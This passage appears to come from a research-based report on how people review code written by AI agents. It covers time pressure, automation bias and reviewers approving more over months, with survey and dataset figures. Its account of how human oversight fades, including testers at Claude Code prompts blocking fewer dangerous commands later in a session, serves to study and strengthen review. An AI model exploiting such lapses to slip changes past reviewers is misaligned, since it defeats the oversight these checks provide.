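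A separate worry is that an AI reviewer may share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about the next five years. Many expected AI to filter out routine problems before a person looked at the code. One doubted that AI could both write and review it, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". This is one developer's opinion. Shen and colleagues didn't test it, which would have required comparing AI reviewers that used the same model as the code's author with AI reviewers that used a different one.

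They did find that a second opinion from the same model may add little. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again at high effort and gave the same verdict every time. If an AI reviewer misses ten of 20 faults, running the same model again might leave all ten, while a different reviewer that also misses half, but independently of the first, would leave about five.

Using a different model doesn't always solve this. The shop's agent refunded $5 because nobody had told it how the shop divides discounts. If an AI reviewer from another company sees only the same one-sentence request, it lacks the same information and may also accept $5. The shop would do better to give the reviewer something the agent didn't have, such as the written policy or a set of past refunds.

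Teams can also treat an AI reviewer's rejections and acceptances differently. If one change in six is wrong, about two thirds of Opus's rejections at high effort would be justified, so it makes sense for the submitter to look into each one before a colleague spends time on the change. An acceptance is weaker evidence and shouldn't move a change to a lower tier. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* similarly recommends presenting the AI judge's verdicts as probabilities and leaving the decision to the reviewer.

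### Who pays for the checking

Reviewers can read selectively only if someone has tested the change, kept it to a manageable size and explained what it is for. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. One respondent complained about AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

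Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% of respondents had seen the number needing review increase. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor issue for 60.7% and a major problem for 25.9%. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and the survey did not measure the hours lost. AI reviewers can also add to the work. One developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it.

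The imbalance is worst in open-source projects, where a stranger can submit a change in minutes and a volunteer has to deal with it. A company gains the ten minutes saved but also loses the hour, so it has a reason to correct the problem. But it has to notice the problem first, and 24% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track no code review metrics.

One remedy is to make submitters prepare their changes for review. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of respondents wanted the automated checks or tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-written change, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person will maintain the code. When asked for one team rule they would change, a third of those who gave a usable answer proposed requiring evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database change. Others wanted to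 limit how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open. At the shop, the developer who prompts an agent to refactor the refund code could be required to run the comparison with last year's returns and attach the results. The agent could do much of that work, and the reviewer could start with the rounding step.

Such requirements can discourage newcomers, who may not know what a project expects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than its researchers would otherwise have expected. Most of the survey's respondents wanted newcomers to still be able to contribute. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written code and had little commitment to the project, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the code before reviewing it, while 12.6% would close submissions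 that looked like unmodified AI output.

Companies can also change how much code reaches reviewers and who is available to check it. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises moving people and money to the later stages of development, where the work piles up. Woodruff would have developers generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review their own agents' work before asking a colleague to. A team that did both would have fewer changes to sort and more people to read them, so it would have the capacity to put doubtful cases in the higher tier.

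## Whether short deadlines make review worse or only faster

A team with more code changes than it has time to review can add reviewers or limit incoming code, but either takes time to arrange. Until then, its reviewers have to hurry. They may miss more faults, or they may only cut out wasted time. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have studied several kinds of time pressure.

### A deadline, a queue and a demand for speed

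A fixed deadline limits the time for reviewing a particular change. If a shop releases a refund fix at six o'clock and the reviewer receives it at half past five, she has thirty minutes, however long the change needs. A queue of twelve pull requests sets no limit on any one of them, but the longer she spends on one, the longer the other eleven wait. She can also feel pressure to hurry when nothing is due and little is waiting, for instance because her manager counts merged changes or the author keeps asking for approval.

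Each of these needs its own remedy. Postponing the release gives her more time for the refund fix but does nothing about the other eleven changes. A second reviewer would shorten the queue, but wouldn't help someone who thinks careful reviewing will hurt her performance rating.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others. Of those who answered the question, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Asked to compare, 42% said they felt it more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Interviewees' reasons included the number of changes, the wish to unblock colleagues and impatient authors. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. Another complained that leaders see how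 fast AI can write code but don't allow for the time needed to review it.

Keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had also become harder for 56% of reviewers and easier for 22%. 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. These answers show that reviewers feel rushed and dissatisfied, but they don't measure how many faults reviewers miss. A reviewer who is less thorough than she would like may still catch the faults that matter.

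### Ten defects in an hour or half an hour

Suppose a change contains ten defects. A reviewer who spends 60 minutes on it finds six, and one who spends 30 minutes finds four.

| | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Review effectiveness | 60% | 40% |
| Review efficiency | 6 an hour | 8 an hour |

The second half hour of review finds only two more defects, so the shorter review finds fewer defects in total but more per hour. This happens whenever reviewers find the easy defects first.

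Whether the team should prefer the shorter review depends on how it uses the time saved. Suppose a second change, also with ten defects, is waiting. If the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each change, she finds eight defects and misses twelve. If she spends the whole hour on the first change and the team merges the second unread, she finds six and misses fourteen, so splitting the hour is better. But suppose the second change exists only because managers told everyone to produce more. Without it, she would have spent the hour on the first change and missed four defects. With it, she misses twelve, even though she finds a third more defects per hour.

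Two reviewers could also spend 30 minutes each on the same change. If each misses 60% of the defects independently of the other, together they miss 36% and find 6.4 of the 10 on average, slightly more than one person finds in an hour. If they tend to miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds much less.

Review can sometimes be made faster without finding fewer defects. In the formal inspections that began in the 1970s, reviewers prepared alone and then met to go through the code together. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts Votta's later finding that most defects were found during preparation. Johnson and Tjahjono then compared inspections with and without meetings and found no significant difference in the defects detected, so teams could save time by dropping the meeting. Today's reviewers have no such meeting to drop, so they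 can save more time only by spending less of it reading the code.

### Experiments that put people under pressure

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to code review. In it, 54 students at Aalto University in Finland reviewed requirements, which are written descriptions of what a program should do. They looked for defects such as contradictory rules or missing instructions for when a cash machine runs out of money. They also wrote outline test cases from the same requirements.

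The researchers used a crossover design. One group worked under time pressure in the first session, on a cash machine, and without it in the second, on an online shop. The other group did the reverse. Most students took part in both sessions, which gave 97 observations and made it less likely that one condition had the better students.

Students under pressure earned more course credit for finishing early, but nobody had to stop at a set time. The researchers multiplied these students' points by 1.8 if they finished in five minutes and lowered the multiplier by 0.02 for each additional minute, to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85.

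| Average results from Mäntylä and colleagues | With time pressure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Time pressure clearly raised efficiency. Students under pressure found more defects per hour, by 0.65 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is a medium effect by convention. They also found about half a defect less on average. This difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.59 standard deviations to a gain of 0.20, so the true loss could be nearly as large as the gain in efficiency.

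Mäntylä and colleagues think that time pressure makes people find fewer defects only because they spend less time looking. Students who worked longer found more defects (a correlation of 0.43), but those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. If this is right, a reviewer with a thirty-minute deadline does about as well as a relaxed reviewer who happens to stop after thirty minutes.

However, the pressure was mild, since the experiment was worth only 3.6% of the course points. The researchers did not record how serious each defect was, so a hurried student who found four spelling-level problems and missed the empty cash machine defect would have scored the same as one who did the opposite.

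An earlier experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen found a clearer loss. Participants tested software by hand, and those with restricted time found significantly fewer defects but more per hour. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, quotes the conclusion that several hurried testers together could find about as many defects with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort. Someone would then have to sort out the duplicate reports. Mäntylä and colleagues later acknowledged that the two groups had worked under different conditions, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

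### Why the studies disagree

Kuutila and colleagues compared the papers that measured actual outcomes. Seven found that time pressure raised efficiency, two found that it helped up to a point and then hurt, and two found that it lowered efficiency. On quality, they counted nine papers as finding a decline and three as finding the opposite, although two of those three found no difference. They also counted weak and strong results equally. For example, the nine include the requirements experiment, even though its half-defect loss could easily be due to chance.

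Like Mäntylä and colleagues, Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the task. If so, the size of the loss depends on whether the task lets them work faster. In an experiment on writing database queries, people under time pressure did not get more done per minute, and on simple tasks they wrote fewer correct queries. A partly written query is useless, whereas someone who skims a page of requirements can still find problems in it.

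Code review includes both kinds of work. Collecting comments on a change resembles the requirements task, where each extra defect found is useful. Checking whether a partial refund is correct is more like writing a query, because the reviewer learns nothing until the calculation is finished. A case study at a telecom company supports the distinction. Time pressure was selected as the root cause of 40% of all defects, but of 70% of those in algorithms and only 17% of those where functions were missing or wrong. Short deadlines may therefore harm the review of complex logic most, and Singh and colleagues found that reviewers already accept more faulty edits there.

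The experiments also used different kinds of pressure. A reward for speed lets a slow reader continue if she is willing to lose a few points, while a time limit stops her before she finishes. Mäntylä and colleagues chose a reward because a fixed limit might not hurry the fastest students and might make the slowest give up. A release deadline works like a time limit, so their mild result may be too optimistic for reviews done just before a release. It may apply better to an ordinary queue, where the reviewer can still choose to spend another twenty minutes on a change.

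Finally, the experiments ended before anyone had to deal with the missed defects. Most models of whole software projects assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, in some models because the team has to repair more errors later. In the ten-defect example, the shorter review saves 30 minutes but misses two more defects, so it saves time overall only if repairing them later takes less than 15 minutes each on average. A misspelt label might be fixed that quickly, but a refund error that customers have to report will take longer.

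### Where the advice on reading speed comes from

Teams that want a rule for review speed often come across the number 200, which appears in two pieces of advice, one about lines per hour and the other about lines per review.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) supports the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour. The researchers analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, in which individuals record and review their own work. The review rate affected how many defects developers removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Code reviews within the recommended limit found more than half of the defects.

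The limit of 200 lines per review comes from a study at Cisco Systems by Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers there did 2,500 reviews in ten months, using his company's review tool. Based on the study, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends keeping reviews to 200 lines, or 400 at most, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. According to a summary on mikeconley.ca, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

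The two studies therefore suggest quite different speeds. The agent's 140-line refund fix would take 42 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour and about 17 minutes at 500. A team whose agents open thirty such changes a day would need 21 hours of reviewing at the slower speed and about 8.4 hours at the faster one.

Neither study proves that slowing down would help. The Cisco developers chose their own reading speed, so they may have read simple, clean code quickly and difficult code slowly. Clean code has few defects to find at any speed, and the number found per line doesn't show how many were there. Kemerer and Paulk addressed more of the alternative explanations, but their developers reviewed their own programs. A reviewer who has never seen the refund code may need more than 42 minutes to understand it.

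Limits based on line counts may be even less suitable for AI-written code. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, some participants said they spent longer on complex code with an AI label because they suspected the complexity was unnecessary. Such a limit would leave them too little time for that code. Reading speed is more useful as a warning. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines in twenty minutes has almost certainly not read them all, but a pace of 200 lines an hour doesn't prove that she understood them.

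### How a growing queue could lead to missed defects

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a causal model of what months of growing queues do to reviewers, which experiments with a single task can't show. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners wrote publicly, and sampled 3,100 of them. Language models attached short codes and supporting quotations to the sample, and the researchers then worked out the causal links themselves. The model has 26 factors and 67 relationships.

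In the model, coding agents increase review load, which lowers review effectiveness in two ways. Reviewers with more to read skim code they would otherwise have worked through. The load also lowers their motivation to review well, which makes their reviews even shallower. Shallower reviews take less time and find fewer defects. A team can respond by moving hours from coding to reviewing, but developers who dislike reviewing may then lose more motivation.

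The effects can compound because reviewers who skim learn less about the code and get less practice at finding faults, so they may do worse on the next change even if they have enough time. The model also includes review policies, and a rule that demands careful checking should make reviews deeper and slower. Its effect on waiting times depends on whether it covers every change or only the risky ones.

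Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a theory that others should test. The documents contain opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and enthusiastic early adopters write more than most developers do. AI may also have written some of the texts. If hundreds of people say that overloaded reviewers skim, they may all have seen it happen, or they may have read each other's posts.

The model is still useful because it separates causes that need different remedies. If load makes reviewers skim only because they run out of time, more time should restore their effectiveness, but it may not be enough if they have also lost the will to review carefully. Mäntylä and colleagues found no drop in motivation, but a session with a small reward could hardly have caused one. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than it used to and 24% disagreed,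 which fits the model but doesn't link the strain to missed defects. Researchers could test whether time is the only cause by giving every reviewer 30 minutes per change but assigning two changes to some and ten to others. If those with ten changes found fewer defects per change, a lack of time could not be the only cause.

### Hurried experts with an AI adviser

No published experiment appears to have varied the time allowed for reviewing AI-generated code. Tang and colleagues gave everyone up to 20 minutes per task, and Gao and colleagues recorded how long people took, but neither compared a short limit with a longer one. The best substitutes are experiments in which people use AI advice to make other kinds of decisions under time pressure.

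In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds. The estimates came from a real AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

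The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert moved from her original estimate towards the AI's, from 0 if she ignored the AI to 1 if she copied it. If she first said 20%, the AI said 40% and she settled on 30%, her reliance was 0.5. They also counted cases of automation bias, in which an expert was right at first but changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test.

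| Results from Rosbach and colleagues | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Hurried experts relied on the AI slightly more, a statistically significant difference. On average the extra reliance did no visible harm, since experts with the AI and ten seconds were still closer to the truth than experts working alone without a time limit. In both conditions, experts abandoned a correct answer for bad advice in about 7% of judgments. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, but with only 19 such cases in each condition, this could be due to chance. The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right,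 so the rate was higher among judgments where the AI was wrong.

A later analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), estimated how much weight the experts gave to each source. They gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first judgment. They gave it more weight when they had to hurry, but still slightly less than their own judgment. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence was not a sign of independent judgment.

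Unlike the pathologists in the study, code reviewers can run tests and question the author, and they usually have minutes or hours instead of seconds. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even pathologists' real deadlines are more like a queue of work than a countdown. They also cite one study in which time pressure increased people's dependence on automation and another in which it reduced that dependence. The pathology results are therefore a reason to test whether hurried code reviewers follow an AI reviewer's verdict more closely, but not a basis for predicting by how much.

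### What each view predicts when time is halved

Suppose the shop cuts each reviewer's time from four hours a day to two, while its agents keep submitting the same number of changes.

If reviewers must understand everything they approve, halving their review time means that a reviewer who needs 40 minutes per change can approve three a day instead of six. She catches as many faults per change as before, but the queue grows. Many respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they would block AI-written code that they could not verify in time. The shop can check whether its own reviewers do this. If they have half the time and still approve six changes a day, they have probably lowered their standard.

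Supporters of explanations would expect a smaller loss, because an explanation can show the reviewer the agent's assumption about discounts and lead her straight to the line that matters. But the pathology results suggest that hurried people may also lean more on a wrong explanation. Halving the time should then make good explanations more valuable and bad ones more harmful. It may be safer to have the reviewer write the explanation. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing software in which time pressure shifted people's attention from details to higher-level topics. Participants searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to justify their choice in writing. At the shop, the reviewer could be required to write one sentence on why $5 is the right refund before she can approve it.

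If sound trust comes from experience and team habits, short deadlines should harm practised reviewers less than new ones. In the requirements experiment, students who had reviewed requirements before found 5.0 defects under pressure and 4.5 without it, while the others found 4.0 and 4.9. This fits the expectation but was not statistically significant. Research on auditors, who also check other people's work for errors, has found a similar pattern. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) reports that auditors did worse as time pressure rose, especially on complex tasks, and that experienced ones made fewer errors under it. An experiment on software maintenance found the reverse, with less knowledgeable participants gaining more from time pressure (16% against 6%). All of these studies compared individuals,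 so they don't show whether a team keeps its shared habits under time pressure. The shop would also have to protect its weekly discussion of faults, which is easy to cancel when reviewing time is short.

Short deadlines should harm selective checking the least at first, because tests and AI reviewers run just as fast and people can skip low-risk changes. But AI tools may not free as much time as supporters hope. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, although most thought it made their reviews faster and better. This doesn't show that the tools fail, because busy reviewers may be more likely to use them.

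Two reviewers with four hours each have 480 minutes a day, and the earlier three-tier plan needs 380. Halving their time leaves 240 minutes. The five high-risk changes still take 200 minutes and the fifteen low-risk ones take 30, which leaves ten minutes for the ten medium-risk changes. Each would get one minute instead of fifteen, too little time to notice that a refactor has changed how the shop rounds refunds.

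## Whether rising approval reflects earned trust or fading attention

Deadlines affect reviewers briefly, but months of reviewing the same agent's code can also change how they work. In public projects, people who keep reviewing agents' code tend to approve more of it as they gain experience. This may be because they have learned that the code is good or because they have stopped looking closely.

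### Why approval might rise

Suppose the shop's reviewer approves half of an agent's changes in January and three quarters in June. The rise is justified if the agent improved, or if she learned that it was always better than she had thought and stopped holding up sound changes. It isn't justified if it comes from habituation, a decline in attention after repeated exposure to similar items that caused no trouble. After sixty harmless changes, she expects the next one to be harmless too and barely reads it.

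| | The agent improves | The reviewer learns it is dependable | The reviewer habituates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Fewer, as there are fewer faults | Fewer needless ones | Fewer, even about real faults |
| Reading time | Similar or shorter | Shorter where the agent has done well | Shorter everywhere |
| Share of faulty changes approved | Similar | Similar | Higher |
| Faults reaching customers | Fewer | Similar | More, unless the agent also improves |

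Reviewers comment less in all three cases, so counting comments can't settle the question. Reading time would be more useful, but public project histories don't record it. The clearest sign of habituation is that the reviewer approves a larger share of the faulty changes, which can be measured only if someone knows which changes were faulty.

### How 400 reviewers changed over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for these patterns in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. They studied 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests over the seven months ending in July 2025. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, and also divided the reviews into tenths from first to last.

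| Reviews of agents' pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, by half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from opening to review, by half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Approved, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes, first and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation under a growing workload better than earned trust alone. They argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, reviewers would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as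 before.

However, comments don't show how closely reviewers read the code. If the code has fewer faults in June, a reviewer who still reads every line will have less to say. A reviewer with no objections is also more likely to approve, so approvals and comments would tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

The approval rate is also easy to misread because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. On GitHub, a reviewer can approve, request changes or only comment, and about 61% of reviews in the first tenth were comments only, compared with 52% in the last. A reviewer who comments on a change twice and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, even though she approved the only change she saw. If the next change needs only one round of comments before she approves it, her rate for that change is 50%. Some of the rise may therefore come from agents needing fewer rounds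 of comments.

Some comments give instructions to an AI tool instead of evaluating the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev and compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the same repositories (shared codebases). They classified 26% of people's comments on agents' work as such instructions, for example a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human work. Developers who learn to write better prompts may need fewer of these instructions, which would lower their comment counts even if they read just as carefully.

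The longer delay is equally ambiguous. The 13.5 hours are counted from when the pull request opened, so they include the time it waited for a reviewer. Yu and colleagues infer that changes waited longer in the queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them, but they had no record of reading time.

### What the controls rule out

If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they would have approved more human-written code too. Yu and colleagues checked this with 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. General leniency is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in approval of agents' work, but improvements in the agents could.

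The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approvals. But the changes could have contained fewer mistakes.

The best evidence against the idea that approval rose because agents improved comes from comparing the effects of reviewers' experience and the calendar date. A new model reaches all its users at about the same time, so if better models explained the rise, approval should follow the date rather than each person's number of past reviews. The researchers estimated both effects together for 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with the date for only 46%. This is only suggestive, because each person's experience also grows over time, and the typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably.

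Experience can also improve the code a reviewer receives. A developer who has prompted an agent for months knows which tasks suit it and how to describe them. She may get better changes than a newcomer from the same model, and so have good reason to approve more of them.

Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers changed, rather than one vendor's product. But all these agents received updates during 2025. Among all repeat reviewers, only the rise for Copilot was clearly distinguishable from zero. GitHub's documentation from July 2025 described Copilot's coding agent as a preview "subject to change".

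Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks the most important measure, the quality of the agents' code over time. If quality improved, reviewers were right to approve more of the code. Merging can't substitute for this measure, since *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that a merge does not reliably indicate quality.

### Whether the comments got worse

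A reviewer who has stopped paying attention might still comment, but vaguely or repetitively. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this in a September follow-up using 10,104 inline comments from the same reviews. They expected the wording to worsen before approval rose, which would have given teams an early warning.

Both predictions failed. None of the four measures of review comments declined significantly: variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of word choice, density of technical references such as function names, and the share of comments that asked a question or proposed an action. That share was 73.3% in the first tenth of reviews and 70.7% in the last tenth, while the average comment length went from 17.6 to 17.5 words. Changes in the approval rate also tended to come before changes in technical references, not after them.

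Reviewers therefore commented less often, but their comments were about as long and as specific as before. This counts against their all having written empty comments out of habit. It doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer who reads half of the changes carefully and approves the rest unread would leave the same kind of comments.

The follow-up did find one change. It used a language model to represent the meaning of reviewers' comments as numbers, and later comments differed from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. But reviewers changed in different directions, and the code under review may have changed too. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer will write different comments when a project moves from its login page to its payment code.

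The researchers suggest using this signal to monitor habituation. However, they trained their program only to predict whether comments came from the later half of a reviewer's sequence. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.74, while a program that always predicted "later" would have scored 0.71.

### Fewer merges without human review

Some repository data, however, show human review of agents' work becoming more common. Before building their causal model, Agarwal and colleagues analysed pull requests up to February 2026 from 2,860 public repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about the level for human pull requests, which had stayed near 14%. The median time to merge agents' work rose from roughly 20 minutes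 in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while for human work it rose from about five hours to eight.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the habituation finding, because oversight seems to strengthen in one dataset and weaken in the other. But Yu and colleagues examined what people do when they review, while Agarwal and colleagues recorded whether anyone reviewed at all. A project could start requiring human review of every agent's change and still get only a quick glance at each. The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025, soon after the unreviewed share began to fall.

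Reviewing more changes can by itself raise the approval rate. Suppose a team reviews only its AI agent's ten riskiest changes each month and approves three. It then also starts reviewing ten simple changes a month that it used to merge unread, and approves eight of them. Its approval rate rises from 30% to 55%, although nobody has become less careful.

The fall in unreviewed merges may also reflect changes at a few projects. In every month, the median project merged almost none of its agents' pull requests without review, so the high overall share came from a minority of projects. Projects merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, 41% of their refactors and 25% of their bug fixes, while the rates for human work ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects chose what to review according to perceived risk, which would mean that some saw little risk in agents'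 refactors.

### Whether the person who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer

An independent reviewer is someone other than the author, but an agent's pull request has no obvious author. Agarwal and colleagues show that much depends on who counts as the author.

| Who reviewed merged pull requests (average across projects) | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
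| Only the author, or the person who prompted the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures cover the whole period and weight every project equally, so the share without human review is higher than the early 2026 figure.

Agent-written code gets either much less or much more independent review than human-written code, depending on who counts as its author. Someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48.0% of human-written pull requests. For agent-written ones, the figure is 25.4% if the developer who prompted the agent counts as the author, and 65.5% if the agent does, because the developer then counts as an independent reviewer.

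The shop's developer is arguably a reviewer, because she didn't write the code and knows what she wanted from it. But if she never thought about partial refunds when she wrote the prompt, she may well miss the $5 error when she reviews the result. Her comments may also be mostly instructions to the agent, so her name in the discussion doesn't prove that she evaluated the code.

GitHub's rules are closer to treating her as the author. According to *Review output from Copilot*, her approval of Copilot's pull request doesn't count towards the number a repository requires, so another reviewer must approve it. Rahman and colleagues describe similar policies in some open-source projects, which allow AI assistance but make the human contributor responsible for understanding and maintaining the code. These rules assign responsibility but don't show who finds more faults. Still, a study of independent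 checking should probably count her as the author, because she and the agent can share a misunderstanding. Reporting her reviews separately would let readers apply either definition.

The second approval does not have to come from a person either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number. The option is off by default, but future studies of approval rates will have to separate human approvals from AI approvals.

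### Counting the faults that reviewers miss

Studies of merged code give some idea of how much trust agents deserved. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched AIDev for pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. They found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. That makes it harder to justify approving agents' work more readily than people's, as reviewers did by June 2025. But people may give agents different tasks, and the study doesn't show whether agents' code was getting better or worse.

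Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Yet Codex had the highest rate of later fixes among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied.

Even one measure can give conflicting results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested whether developers modify merged code sooner when Devin wrote it than when a human did. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that they do. When they allowed for lines in the same repository often changing together, only three did.

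Measuring review activity cannot replace counting faults. Across all the repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found slightly less review activity on the agents' changes that later needed a fix than on those that didn't. Within the same repository, however, a change with ten times as much activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more comments and contain more faults.

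Defect rates after merging, which Yu and colleagues suggest in the follow-up as the cleanest test of habituation, would help but aren't enough. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the reviewer stops ten of the faulty ones. Later, a better model submits only eight faulty changes in 100, and she stops two. The number of faults reaching customers falls from ten to six, although she now catches 25% of them instead of 50%. To detect her decline, a researcher has to count the faults she stopped as well as those she missed.

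To tell earned trust from fading attention, researchers could randomly sample the pull requests each reviewer assessed early and late, including those she didn't approve, and have experts look for faults without knowing the date or her decision. They could do this with pull requests that are already public.

Teams could start with a smaller version, the second inspection that Yu and colleagues recommend when someone has approved many changes in a row. This would show whether the approvals were sound. They also recommend rotating reviewers, which is riskier. Rotation could help if reviewers' attention has faded, but if they have learned where the agent is dependable, it replaces them with people who know less.

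The other way to tell earned trust from fading attention is to plant faults and see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic ran a similar test on the prompts that ask users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to approve a command before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one harmless-looking prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous one. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence that people can become less careful as they approve more. However, approving a command is much quicker than reviewing code, a session is much shorter than seven months, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts.

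People who approve more actions can stay alert in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder calls the increase in interruptions small.

Planting faults in code review would take more preparation, because the team would have to agree to it and remove every planted fault before merging. But it would require far fewer reviews. If the share of faults that reviewers catch fell from 50% to 25%, a study would need roughly 60 faults from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming the faults are independent. If 5% of the agents' changes are faulty, experts would have to re-examine about 1,200 changes from each period to find that many. With planted faults, researchers would need only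 about 60 altered changes in each period, spread across many reviewers.

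## Whether training and working methods make reviewers more accurate

A team can plant faults in code to measure how many errors a reviewer misses. To help her miss fewer, it could train her, give her instructions or a checklist, or change the order in which she reads the code or how much she reads at a time. Training improves review only if it makes people better at telling correct code from faulty code. A course can lead people to trust or use an AI tool more without improving that skill.

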